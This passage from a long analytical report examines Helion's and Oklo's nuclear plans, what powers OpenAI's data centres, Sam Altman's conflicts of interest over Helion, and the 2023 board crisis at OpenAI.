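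Helion's numbers have some support if it starts with the easier fuel, deuterium and tritium. *Study of field reversed configuration stability during super-Alfvénic acceleration and translation* (2025), from INFUSE, a US programme that pairs fusion companies with national laboratories, projects an energy gain of about 2 for that fuel at 20 tesla. That could be enough for net electricity if the machine recovers energy very efficiently. However, the projection extends a trend from earlier experiments, and Helion publishes too little data for outsiders to tell whether its newest machine follows that trend. "They don't publish, and that's a stance they take," Carter said.

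Helion's engineers still have basic questions about how the rings form and merge. In 2026 the company was building a test machine to study this, called Tiny Merge, which is less than an eighth the size of Polaris. GeekWire's *Helion makes big bet on Tiny Merge fusion testbed* reports that Helion hoped to have it running by the end of the summer, which would leave about two years to use the results in designing the power station.

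### The plant for Microsoft

Helion is already building that power station, Orion, at Malaga in Washington State. Work on the site began in July 2025. Jordan Blum reported in Fortune that in February 2026 the company was not yet assembling the fusion machine, and that the machine's design needed more work (*Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature*, 2026).

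Licensing has been the easy part for Helion. US regulators treat fusion machines much like particle accelerators, and in June the Washington State Department of Health granted the company licences for radioactive materials and air emissions. The American Nuclear Society's *Helion secures new licenses from Washington* (2026) relays Helion's statement that no other company has the licences needed for a fusion power plant. The licences remove one possible cause of delay, but the department assessed whether Helion could run the plant safely, not whether the plant would generate electricity. Helion was also still finalising its connection to the local grid, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Helion secures fusion plant licences*.

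Helion's schedule has become vaguer. Helion (2025) said it was on track to deliver electricity to Microsoft by 2028. Helion's *The world's first fusion power plant* now gives that year for "initial operations", without defining them. Jackie Siebens, the company's public affairs director, told a conference in the summer of 2026 that "in no universe" would the plant, Orion, reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. She said the contract with Microsoft requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of that year. Neuhauser could not establish whether meeting that requirement includes supplying any electricity.

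The change is smaller than it sounds because the plan already included a year of ramping up to full power. In February Kirtley still expected "first electrons to the grid in 2028". But Helion no longer makes that promise, the part people could check, on its website. If Helion misses the contract date, it will owe penalties to Microsoft and to Constellation, the energy company handling the sale.

Helion's earlier forecasts have all been too hopeful. In 2014 Kirtley said the company could have a reactor running in three years, and in 2023 he expected it to generate fusion power by 2024. This record fits the charge that Altman's interests have made him too optimistic, since he chaired the company for most of that time and has a large stake in it. But it is only modest evidence, because the forecasts were mostly Kirtley's, and people with no money in fusion have also made overoptimistic predictions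 about it for decades. Altman's influence seems to have been on the pace of the work. Kirtley told Blum, "A question I get from Sam is, 'How do we move faster?'"

Other fusion companies have later dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which uses a more conventional doughnut-shaped machine, plans a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia for the early 2030s. Zap Energy, in Washington State, has added fission to its plans as a hedge, according to GeekWire. Carter thinks a pilot fusion plant is feasible in the 2030s, so Helion could be several years late and still be among the first.

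### Eight hundred machines by 2030

Press reports in 2026 said that OpenAI might buy 5 GW from Helion by 2030 and 50 GW by 2035, and that its share would be 12.5 percent of Helion's output. If 5 GW is 12.5 percent, the total is

5 GW ÷ 0.125 = 40 GW,

and at 50 megawatts each, that takes

40 GW ÷ 0.05 GW = 800 machines.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported share | 5 GW | 50 GW |
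| Helion's total output, if that share is 12.5 percent | 40 GW | 400 GW |
| Machines of 50 megawatts | 800 | 8,000 |
| Machines needed for OpenAI alone | 100 | 1,000 |

Helion is building one machine, Orion. If Orion reached full power at the end of 2029, Helion would have a year to bring another 799 machines into service, or about 15 a week. It would then have to add 7,200 more in five years, or about four a day. By 2035 its machines would have slightly more capacity than all the fission reactors now operating in the world.

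The 12.5 percent may be a misleading guide to what Helion would build, so it is fairer to look at OpenAI's share alone. Helion, which employs about 600 people, would still have to build 100 machines by 2030 to supply that share. It could build fewer if later machines were larger, but it would then need to design and test a new size in the same few years.

Helion plans to build its machines in factories, which can raise output very quickly once a design is settled. It has its own plant for capacitors, which are among its main costs. Polaris alone needs enough of them to fill 150 shipping containers. If each commercial machine needed as many, 800 machines would need 120,000 containers' worth. Industry could eventually make that many, but a company would take a great risk by ordering them before it had seen one machine work. That makes the 2030 figure close to impossible, even if all of Helion's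 physics turns out to be right. The 2035 figure would require Orion to succeed almost at once and then a faster expansion than any kind of power station has ever had.

### Oklo's fast reactor

Oklo's reactor, Aurora, relies on better-proven physics. It resembles Experimental Breeder Reactor II, which the US government ran in Idaho from 1964 to 1994.

In a fission reactor, uranium atoms split and release heat and neutrons, and the neutrons split more atoms. Most reactors use water to carry away the heat and to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. Engineers call Aurora a fast reactor because it uses liquid sodium, which carries heat very well but hardly slows the neutrons.

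Sodium stays liquid up to about 880 degrees Celsius at normal pressure, so the reactor does not need the high-pressure vessel of a water-cooled plant. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and leaks have caused problems at several fast reactors. The Idaho reactor had a good record. In a 1986 test, its operators cut off the flow of coolant at full power without triggering an emergency shutdown. The reactor shut itself down because the metal expanded as it got hotter and let more neutrons escape.

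Fast neutrons are less likely to split uranium, so Aurora needs richer fuel. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. Fuel for ordinary reactors contains up to 5 percent, while Aurora needs nearly 20 percent. Russia was long the only commercial supplier of such fuel, and a 2024 American law bans Russian uranium after a period of waivers. For Oklo's first reactor, the government has allocated the company about five tonnes of material recovered from the old Idaho reactor's fuel.

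Fuel for later reactors will be harder to find. Centrus, the American company furthest ahead in making this fuel, had delivered a little over 900 kilograms by mid-2025. Oklo hopes eventually to recycle used fuel from other reactors, which a fast reactor can burn, but it would first have to build a recycling plant.

Oklo applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in March 2020 for a licence to build and run a 1.5-megawatt Aurora reactor in Idaho. The commission denied the application in January 2022, saying that Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents or about which parts of the plant its safety depended on. The commission did not find that Aurora was unsafe, and it left Oklo free to apply again. Still, Oklo had almost two years to answer the regulator's questions and did not satisfy it, which is a poor sign for a company whose schedule depends on quick approval.

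The design has since grown to 75 megawatts, fifty times the output of the one in the application. Oklo held a groundbreaking ceremony in Idaho in September 2025 and aimed to start the reactor in late 2027 or early 2028. It had already joined a pilot programme that lets the Department of Energy authorise certain reactors, so the first Aurora could start without waiting for a licence from the commission. That may save time in Idaho, but commercial plants on private land would still need the commission's approval.

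Oklo's best-known customer is Meta, the owner of Facebook. In January 2026 Meta agreed to support a group of Oklo reactors in southern Ohio that would have a total capacity of up to 1.2 gigawatts. The companies hoped to open the first part as early as 2030 and the rest by 2034. The full project would need 16 reactors of 75 megawatts each. If each reactor took as much fuel as Oklo's first allocation, the project would need 80 tonnes, nearly ninety times what Centrus had delivered by mid-2025.

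Oklo's agreement with Meta is stronger than most because Meta promised to pay for some of the power before Oklo has any to sell. Oklo's larger agreement with Switch, a data centre company, covers up to 12 GW (160 reactors) by 2044, but it is not binding. Neither project would supply OpenAI.

### How much nuclear power could arrive before 2030

In 2025, Andrew Chien estimated that less than a gigawatt of new nuclear power could reach the grid before 2030. That still looks reasonable if "new" means newly built reactors. Orion and the first Aurora would add 0.125 GW between them if both met their schedules. TerraPower is building a 0.345 GW reactor in Wyoming, but expected to finish it around 2030 or a little later. Together, all three would add less than half a gigawatt.

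Restarting closed reactors is much faster. Companies planned to reopen three American plants before 2030: Palisades in Michigan (0.8 GW), the former Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania (0.835 GW) and Duane Arnold in Iowa (0.615 GW). Together they would add 2.25 GW, several times as much as the new designs. But Microsoft has contracted to buy the Pennsylvania plant's output and Google most of the Iowa plant's, and very few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

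Large new reactors would add more power, but the United States builds them slowly. The last two, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost. China often finishes a large reactor in five or six years because it has kept the same crews, suppliers and designs in steady use. The United States would need years to rebuild that kind of industry.

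### What OpenAI's data centres run on

OpenAI's sites depend mostly on gas and the public grid, with some new solar, wind and batteries. The site in Abilene, Texas, opened first. The other entries in the table describe plans that OpenAI, its partners or governments had published by early 2026.

| Site | Main sources of electricity |
|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | The grid, with gas turbines on site |
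| Milam County, Texas | New generation and batteries built by SB Energy, SoftBank's energy developer |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | On-site generation that runs on natural gas |
| Saline Township, Michigan | The grid, with new batteries |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | The grid, with new solar, wind and batteries |
| Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates | Gas, solar and nuclear |

None of the American sites has its own reactor, but some of their electricity is nuclear because reactors supply nearly a fifth of the power on the American grid. The campus in Abu Dhabi can also draw on Barakah, a station with four large reactors that opened between 2021 and 2024. Other people ordered all these plants long ago. A data centre that buys existing nuclear power doesn't increase the supply, so unless someone builds another plant, other customers have to get more of their electricity from elsewhere, often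 from gas.

The Abilene data centre's planned capacity of about 1.2 GW would require 24 plants the size of Orion. The 10 GW that OpenAI had secured in the United States by 2026 would require 200.

Gas became the usual choice because companies could get it sooner, though it is no longer quick. Makers of large gas turbines have orders stretching towards the end of the decade, so developers have turned to smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells, which cost more to run but arrive earlier. A site that relies on the grid may have to wait for a transformer or a new transmission line, and a reactor far from the data centre would face the same wait.

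Solar farms and batteries are among the fastest power projects to build, often taking less than two years once permitted. If panels average 25 percent of their rated output, supplying 1 GW around the clock would take at least 4 GW of panels, plus perhaps 15 gigawatt-hours of batteries for an ordinary night. Cloudy weeks would require more of both, or some gas as a backup. The size of such a project is the best argument for nuclear power in the long run, since one large reactor could supply the same power from a small site, but the solar farm and batteries could be running in 2028.

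### Whether an early order helps even if the plant is late

Altman's defenders can accept nearly all of this and still think he is right to back nuclear power now, because someone has to buy the first plant. Solar panels were once far too expensive for ordinary use, and early customers, many of them with government subsidies, paid for the factories that made the panels cheap. The price of panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time total world production has doubled. If Helion's machines followed the same pattern, the 800th would cost about 12 percent as much as the first.

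Early customers have already helped Helion. A contract with Microsoft makes it easier to ask investors for large sums, and in June 2026 the company raised $465 million, partly to speed up work on Orion and expand its capacitor factory. Scientific American concludes that Helion has already changed what the industry believes is possible by treating fusion mainly as a manufacturing problem. An ambitious date can also be useful even if the company misses it. If Helion had aimed for 2040, it might not have built seven prototypes by now, and a working plant in 2032 would still be a historic success despite being four years late.

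The comparison with solar panels has limits, because the first panels already worked and buyers were paying to make them cheaper. Orders for a fusion plant can fund experiments to measure how long its plasma holds heat, but they cannot change the physics. Nuclear fission is also a less encouraging precedent than solar power, because American reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them. South Korea did better by repeating standard designs, as Oklo and Helion hope to do in factories.

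A delay in fusion power would hurt OpenAI and the utilities that serve it more than Helion or Microsoft. Helion's engineers can learn from a late machine, and Microsoft pays for electricity only when it arrives. But OpenAI and its utilities have to choose now what will power the next data centres. If they count on 5 GW of fusion in 2030 and it does not come, they will have to replace it at short notice, probably with gas plants that could then run for another thirty years.

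## Whether Altman gains personally from OpenAI's energy deals

Altman can profit from Helion long before it delivers any electricity, because the value of its shares depends on what investors expect the company to earn. He confirmed under oath that he owns about a third of Helion and that OpenAI has signed two agreements with it. It is harder to tell how much the agreements have added to his wealth, or what part he played in securing them.

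### What Altman owns and what OpenAI pays him

The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* reported in March 2026 that nobody had disclosed the exact size of Altman's stake in Helion. On May 12, Altman confirmed that he owned roughly one third of the company when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, cross-examined him in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. GeekWire reported that financial disclosures in the case valued the stake at about $1.65 billion in late 2025. The disclosures also showed that he held more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI.

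Much of the rest is a $600 million stake in Stripe, a payments company. He has also invested in Reddit and the chipmaker Cerebras, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. Altman has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, and a company as large as OpenAI buys payment services, data, chips and electricity from many suppliers, so some overlap between the two was likely even if he had never suggested a deal.

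OpenAI itself pays Altman a small salary, $66,000 in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. He owns no OpenAI shares directly. He told *Vanity Fair* that he has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment, as Dina reported in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (2026). He now thinks turning down stock was a mistake, and called it a "big trust-destroying thing". Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that would be "closer to true" than money, though he also spoke of doing interesting work and leaving a mark.

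Boards of public companies usually restrict a chief executive's outside investments and pay him largely in the company's own stock, so that he gets richer when the shareholders do. Altman, by contrast, would gain about $333 million from a $1 billion rise in Helion's value, but almost nothing from the same rise in OpenAI's.

His other nuclear company, Oklo, presents less of a problem at the moment. OpenAI has announced no purchase from Oklo, so any gain from such a deal is still hypothetical. Oklo went public in May 2024 by merging with AltC, a shell company that Altman had co-founded for that kind of merger. He gave up the chairmanship in April 2025 to avoid a conflict of interest and leave OpenAI free to pursue energy deals with Oklo. The Next Web's account of his departure gives no figure for any shares he kept.

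### Helion's dealings with OpenAI

Altman brought Helion into Y Combinator in 2014 and became its chairman in 2015. In November 2021 he invested $375 million in its $500 million funding round. He already ran OpenAI, but ChatGPT was a year away and OpenAI used much less electricity than it does today.

In 2023, Microsoft signed the first contract to buy power from Helion, which Altman chaired. Microsoft was also one of the largest investors in OpenAI, which Altman led and which depended on Microsoft's money. The Next Web points out that the question of a conflict of interest came up at the time. The contract alone does not show that Altman used one relationship to help the other, since Microsoft had its own reasons to look for clean electricity.

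OpenAI made its first agreement with Helion in 2024, while Altman was still Helion's chairman. He testified that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion, and described the agreement as a way to "have the opportunity to do that in the future". In January 2025 Helion raised $425 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion.

The *Journal* reported that Altman then proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, as part of a round expected to reach $1 billion. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its January 2025 valuation. The *Journal* also reported that Helion was short of cash at the time and late with the breakthrough it had promised. According to Business Today, OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work. Some stayed out of an internal chat channel about the deal because they feared their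 messages could become evidence in a lawsuit.

OpenAI decided not to invest. In hindsight, the proposed price looks very high. At a $35 billion valuation, $500 million would have bought about 1.4 percent of Helion. That stake would have been worth only about $220 million at the $15.5 billion valuation other investors accepted in June 2026. The comparison is slightly unfair to Altman, because OpenAI's refusal may itself have lowered what others were willing to pay.

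Altman also asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, handled the deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. An investor who wants a large share of OpenAI has an obvious reason to please Altman, whether or not he asks for anything in return. Business Today does not suggest that Altman offered SoftBank better terms in OpenAI in exchange. SoftBank's fund has kept its interest in Helion and took part in the June 2026 round.

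OpenAI would not buy shares, but it obtained the right to buy up to 50 GW of power from Helion by 2035. This is probably the March 2026 agreement that came up at the trial, since its terms match those reported that month. The Next Web noted that the arrangement then under discussion had many unmet conditions, including the choice of a site.

Altman announced on March 23 that he had left Helion's board because Helion and OpenAI were exploring work together "at significant scale". He would keep a financial interest in Helion and stay out of any negotiations, Lamba (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*. A Helion spokesperson said the company had announced no new customers beyond Microsoft and the steelmaker Nucor. This was true, but it did not rule out an unannounced agreement.

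Without OpenAI's money, Helion lowered its fundraising target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. Helion (2026) then announced on June 4 that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, including the new money. Thrive Capital, which has close ties to Altman and a large investment in OpenAI, led the round, so the price is somewhat weaker evidence of what an unconnected investor would pay for Helion. But the investors also included Lux Capital and Bill Ford, the executive chairman of Ford Motor Company, who had less obvious reason to do Altman a favour.

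Some reports of the funding round, including Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (2026), still described Altman as Helion's chairman, although he had left the board more than two months earlier. But he kept his shares, and in October Stenlund's *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (2026) put his holding at about a third of the company.

Stenlund reported a US government plan to invest $175 million in Helion in return for non-voting shares, which would amount to about 1.1 percent of the company at June's valuation. The money would help Helion develop chips that can handle the huge electrical pulses its machines need. Stiffler (2026), in *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award*, described the award as potential. If it goes through, the government will own a small stake in Helion, whose largest individual investor is Altman.

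### How a contract adds value before any power flows

Helion has no electricity to sell, so investors have to estimate two things: the chance that its machines will work, and what the company would be worth if they did. In its simplest form,

value today = chance of success × value if successful.

A contract with a customer cannot change the physics, but it can raise the second number. Suppose an investor gives Helion a 10 percent chance of success. If the company would then have to find its customers one by one, it might be worth $60 billion. If a buyer like OpenAI had already reserved years of output, it might be worth $100 billion, because Helion could build factories sooner and borrow more cheaply. The contract would raise Helion's value today from $6 billion to $10 billion. Altman's third would gain about $1.3 billion, although OpenAI had paid nothing and received no power. (The figures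 are invented.)

The contract may also make investors more confident that the machines will work, because they assume that OpenAI's experts examined the technology before signing. That assumption would have been misleading, since the employees who reviewed the proposed investment had doubts and OpenAI did not invest. The *Journal* reported in April that Helion had mentioned the contract to prospective investors. But the article also reported OpenAI's refusal, so anyone who invested in June could have read about it.

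There are good reasons to discount the contract's effect. As far as the reports show, OpenAI has the right to buy Helion's power but no obligation to, so it can decline to buy if the power is late or expensive. A careful investor would also give the contract less weight because OpenAI's chief executive owns a third of Helion.

Helion could also show investors that, between January 2025 and June 2026, it had begun building Orion and had fused deuterium and tritium in Polaris. AI data centres' demand for electricity grew too, as *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* points out. Helion's announcement of the funding round mentions Polaris and Orion but not OpenAI.

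The table shows what one third of Helion would be worth at each valuation. It does not account for dilution, the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares to others.

| Occasion | Helion's valuation | One third | Change since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round, January 2025 | $5.4 billion | $1.8 billion | |
| Funding round, June 2026 | $15.5 billion | $5.2 billion | + $3.4 billion |
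| Reported proposal that OpenAI rejected | $35 billion | $11.7 billion | + $9.9 billion |

The court's figure of $1.65 billion is a little below the first row, perhaps because Altman owns slightly less than a third or because someone valued the shares more cautiously. Dilution makes little difference in the later rows. The June round sold 3 percent of the company, so if Altman started with exactly a third and bought no new shares, his stake would have fallen to 32.3 percent, worth about $5 billion.

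Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much of the rise from $5.4 billion to $15.5 billion came from OpenAI's agreements. If they accounted for a tenth of it, Altman's share of that tenth would be about $340 million, roughly 5,000 times his 2024 salary. If they made no difference to investors, he has gained nothing from them.

These gains are on paper. Helion is a private company, so Altman cannot sell his shares on a stock exchange, and they could become worthless if its machines fail. Paper gains can still be useful, because a rise in the value of shares that secure a loan normally lets their owner borrow more. Altman has a line of credit with the bank JPMorgan, secured by shares in start-ups, and has used it to make further investments. Business Today does not say whether his Helion shares are among those he pledged.

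The rejected proposal would have had a much larger effect. OpenAI was to invest $500 million in Helion, half of a funding round that would have valued the company at $35 billion and added nearly $10 billion to the value of Altman's stake. This potential gain doesn't prove that he made the proposal to enrich himself. He had backed Helion for more than a decade and may have thought it was worth that much.

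### What Altman said about his conflicts of interest

Altman testified that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Molo asked what that meant in practice, Altman replied that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

That definition is narrow, because employees study a deal, argue about it and negotiate a price before anyone votes on it. Under Altman's definition, he could suggest that OpenAI invest in his own company, urge his staff to support the idea and still recuse himself by leaving the room before the vote. The *Journal* reported something similar, that Altman took no part in the formal decision on Helion but made employees uneasy by pushing for the investment. His testimony and the *Journal*'s account can therefore both be true, but most people who hear that an executive has recused himself would assume he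 did less to influence the deal.

Altman may have become stricter about recusing himself since then. In March he said he would stay out of the negotiations as well as the final decision. In May he told the court that he knew about the second agreement with Helion but was not familiar with its details. If that is true, he was less involved in that agreement than in the proposed investment.

He also acknowledged that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went into securing energy and computing power. Until March 2026 he did this while chairing Helion, which hoped to sell energy to OpenAI. He had a duty to seek good terms for Helion as a director and for OpenAI as its chief executive. Leaving Helion's board ended his duty as a director, but he still owned a third of the company.

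Molo raised a second deal, in which OpenAI agreed to pay $200 million for data from Reddit. Altman took part in the negotiations although he had a significant stake in Reddit. According to GeekWire, he testified that the deal came out of mediation after a threatened lawsuit, and that OpenAI's directors wanted him involved because he knew the background best. On that account, the directors knew about the conflict and decided that OpenAI needed his knowledge. That is a reasonable decision for a board to make, but it shows that OpenAI did not always require recusal.

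The *Journal* also reported that in the summer of 2025 Altman approached Stoke Space, a rocket company near Seattle, about building data centres in orbit. He proposed that OpenAI either buy the company or take a controlling stake. His husband had invested in Stoke through the couple's family office, Hydrazine. The talks did not lead to a deal, and when reporters asked about them, people close to OpenAI said they were no longer active. In February 2026 Altman called space-based data centres "ridiculous", which surprised some people who had been involved in the talks.

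Stoke and Helion are stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than the number of Altman's investments, because he reportedly proposed that OpenAI put money into each company when he or his family already had a stake in it. By contrast, OpenAI would probably have used a payments company like Stripe whoever was in charge. Altman may have proposed the Stoke and Helion deals without any wish to enrich himself, since investors naturally think first of companies they know and believe in. The risk to OpenAI is much the same either way, because he could persuade it to overpay even if he sincerely believed in the company.

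### How Altman, OpenAI and Helion answer

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He also pointed to the OpenAI nonprofit's stake in the company, which he valued at more than $200 billion, and said he could not have got that much money into a nonprofit in any other way. This is a good reply to the charge that he has impoverished the charity, but it does not answer the charge about Helion, because someone can make an organisation very rich and still steer one of its contracts towards his own company.

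Bret Taylor, who was in a position to know as OpenAI's chair, testified under oath that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article reproduced in Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*.

By contrast, some of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 felt that they knew too little about his start-ups to judge whether he would benefit from deals he made for OpenAI. The next board tightened its policies and set up an audit committee to review conflicts of interest. Altman may have become more open once he was asked for a full list. But OpenAI has never published the details of those safeguards, so outsiders have to rely on Taylor's judgement that they work.

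A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal between Helion and OpenAI, and had left Helion's board to let the companies explore future partnerships. The spokesperson did not mention the earlier proposal that OpenAI invest in Helion.

OpenAI's best defence is that it turned the investment down even though its chief executive wanted the deal and had billions of dollars at stake. If OpenAI had merely been a tool for raising the value of Altman's investments, it would probably have agreed.

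### Congress and the state attorneys general

The *Journal*'s investigation led to two official requests for information in May 2026. On May 8 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether nonprofits' money was being used "to artificially inflate valuations" of start-ups. He asked for a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee and for all the company's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, with a deadline of May 22.

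The letter's main example is a proposed investment in Helion that OpenAI never made. By the time of the letter, most of the money for OpenAI's business came from investors and customers, so donations would probably have paid for little of the deal. Comer's requests still make sense, because if OpenAI's safeguards stopped the investment, the documents he asked for could help show it.

The letter also notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. So if Altman recuses himself from a decision about one of his companies, the next most senior person may also have an interest in it. The letter does not say that Brockman took part in the Helion decisions, or whether his interest in the fund includes Helion shares.

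On May 12, the day Altman testified, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* quotes their charge that Altman has "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". They relied on the *Journal*'s reporting, and their charge is not the finding of an investigation.

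The attorneys general's practical concern was pensions. If OpenAI lists its shares, it will quickly enter the stock indexes that many funds track, and those funds will have to buy it whatever their managers think of Altman. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports that the attorneys general called state pensions likely "forced buyers" in their letter. They wanted the SEC to ensure that OpenAI's filings fully disclose conflicts of interest and executives' transactions.

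They also argued that Altman's interests are only loosely tied to OpenAI's performance because he owns no stock directly. This is true, but giving him stock would do less about Helion than one might expect. Suppose OpenAI overpays Helion by an amount *T*, and that Helion's value rises and OpenAI's falls by the same amount. If Altman owns a fraction *h* of Helion and *s* of OpenAI, he gains

(*h* − *s*) × *T*.

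With a third of Helion and no OpenAI stock, Altman would gain $100 million if OpenAI overpaid Helion by $300 million. If he also owned 5 percent of OpenAI, he would lose $15 million on those shares and still come out $85 million ahead. But the stake might also make him more careful about a scandal, because it would be worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

Both letters have a political background. The *Journal* noted that Comer had supported Musk's work on government spending in 2025, and that critics accuse Musk and other rivals of trying to turn regulators against OpenAI. It described both Musk and Altman as allies of President Trump. The motives of the people requesting the documents do not make the documents less relevant.

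By early December 2026, neither the committee nor the SEC appeared to have announced any findings. The SEC may be examining the matter in private, since it reviews draft listing documents confidentially and OpenAI submitted its draft that way in June. Under SEC rules, the public version must describe most transactions above $120,000 in which an executive or director has a material interest. OpenAI would therefore probably have to describe its Helion agreements before it sold shares to the public. A listing is now expected in 2027 at the earliest, so the disclosure could still be months away.

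A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that ordinary investors would be harmed most if OpenAI's unusual governance failed, and that the SEC had a duty to explain the conflicts of interest to them. Disclosure would let investors decide whether to accept the risk, but it would not remove Altman's interest in Helion.

### What recusal can and cannot do

Recusal protects a company from a bad deal approved by someone with an interest on both sides. It also has legal force, because OpenAI Group is a Delaware corporation and Delaware law generally protects a deal with an insider's company if directors with no stake in it approve it in good faith and know the important facts. The independent directors can compare Helion's offer with others, demand a lower price or refuse.

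They can do this only with the proposals and information that reach them. Altman's subordinates prepare much of this material, and he has great influence over their careers. An employee who writes that Helion's machine will probably fail is telling the boss that the largest of his disclosed holdings may be worthless. This pressure was not decisive, since some OpenAI staff doubted the technology and the company refused to invest. But the employees who avoided the chat channel may have had useful things to say.

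If Altman recuses himself, OpenAI loses the knowledge of the person there who probably knows the most about Helion, which he chaired for more than ten years. But if he takes part, his colleagues have to wonder whether he is advising them or selling Helion to them. The board could ask him to answer written factual questions without recommending a decision, though his choice of facts could still influence it.

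The conflict is hardest to address outside any particular contract, because as chief executive Altman has great influence over how much electricity OpenAI plans to use, how soon it wants it and how much risk it takes on unproven sources. The right to buy 50 GW of fusion power looks like a sensible precaution if OpenAI plans for 250 GW, but absurd if it plans for 10 GW. Even if Altman left every meeting about Helion, the targets he had already set could make a Helion contract much more attractive. He cannot recuse himself from setting those targets without giving up a large part of his job.

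There is little sign so far that Altman's investment in Helion has distorted what OpenAI builds. OpenAI's data centres still run mainly on gas and the public grid, and he has no known personal stake in most of those suppliers. This is only modest evidence in his favour, because Helion had no power to sell and OpenAI could not wait for it. OpenAI's choices will be better evidence if fusion plants start working and it has to choose between Helion and its competitors.

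Selling the Helion shares would remove the conflict, but a third of a private company is hard to sell quickly, and a sudden sale by its best-known backer might frighten other investors. Altman could instead put the shares in a blind trust, where a trustee manages the investments without telling the owner what they are. That would do little good unless the trustee sold the shares, because Altman would know he had put them there.

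OpenAI could do more with the arrangements it already has. Directors without ties to Altman could take charge of any deal with his companies as soon as anyone suggests it, hire their own engineers to assess the technology and ask rival suppliers for bids. They could also publish the audit committee's rules. Altman would still get richer if Helion succeeds, but these steps would make it easier to tell whether OpenAI had chosen Helion on its merits.

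## Whether OpenAI's conduct has matched its stated mission

OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is broad enough to justify almost anything the company does. It can justify a popular product on the grounds that the revenue pays for research, and a large investment on the grounds that it keeps a well-meaning laboratory ahead of its rivals. The mission constrains OpenAI only if it sometimes leads the company to give up money, speed or control. The best evidence of this would be OpenAI giving up one of these for safety before a regulator, a court or a scandal had left it with little alternative.

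### The board that could dismiss Altman

In June 2023 Altman said it was important that the nonprofit's board could fire him. On November 17 four of its six directors fired him, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

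The directors gave the staff no examples of what Altman had done, and the details emerged slowly. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, who wrote that in late 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. The directors also discovered that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies under OpenAI's name. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and earned him nothing, and he gave up the fund in 2024.

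Sutskever compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents for the board, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. Tech Brew reported that one of his memos begins with a list of Altman's habits, the first of which is "Lying". Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told staff in 2023 that she didn't feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", according to Karen Hao's reporting, cited by Fortune (2025).

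These witnesses are serious but not entirely independent. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said that most of his screenshots had come from Murati and that he knew some of what he wrote only second-hand. He also signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return, perhaps because he had changed his mind about Altman or because he feared that OpenAI would collapse without him.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. The lawyers had concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and he rejoined the board. But the *New Yorker* later found that the investigation had produced no written report. Lawyers often advise clients to avoid one, since an opponent might obtain it in a lawsuit. That is reasonable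 advice for an ordinary company, but without a report the public could not tell which accusations the lawyers had examined or what they had concluded about them.

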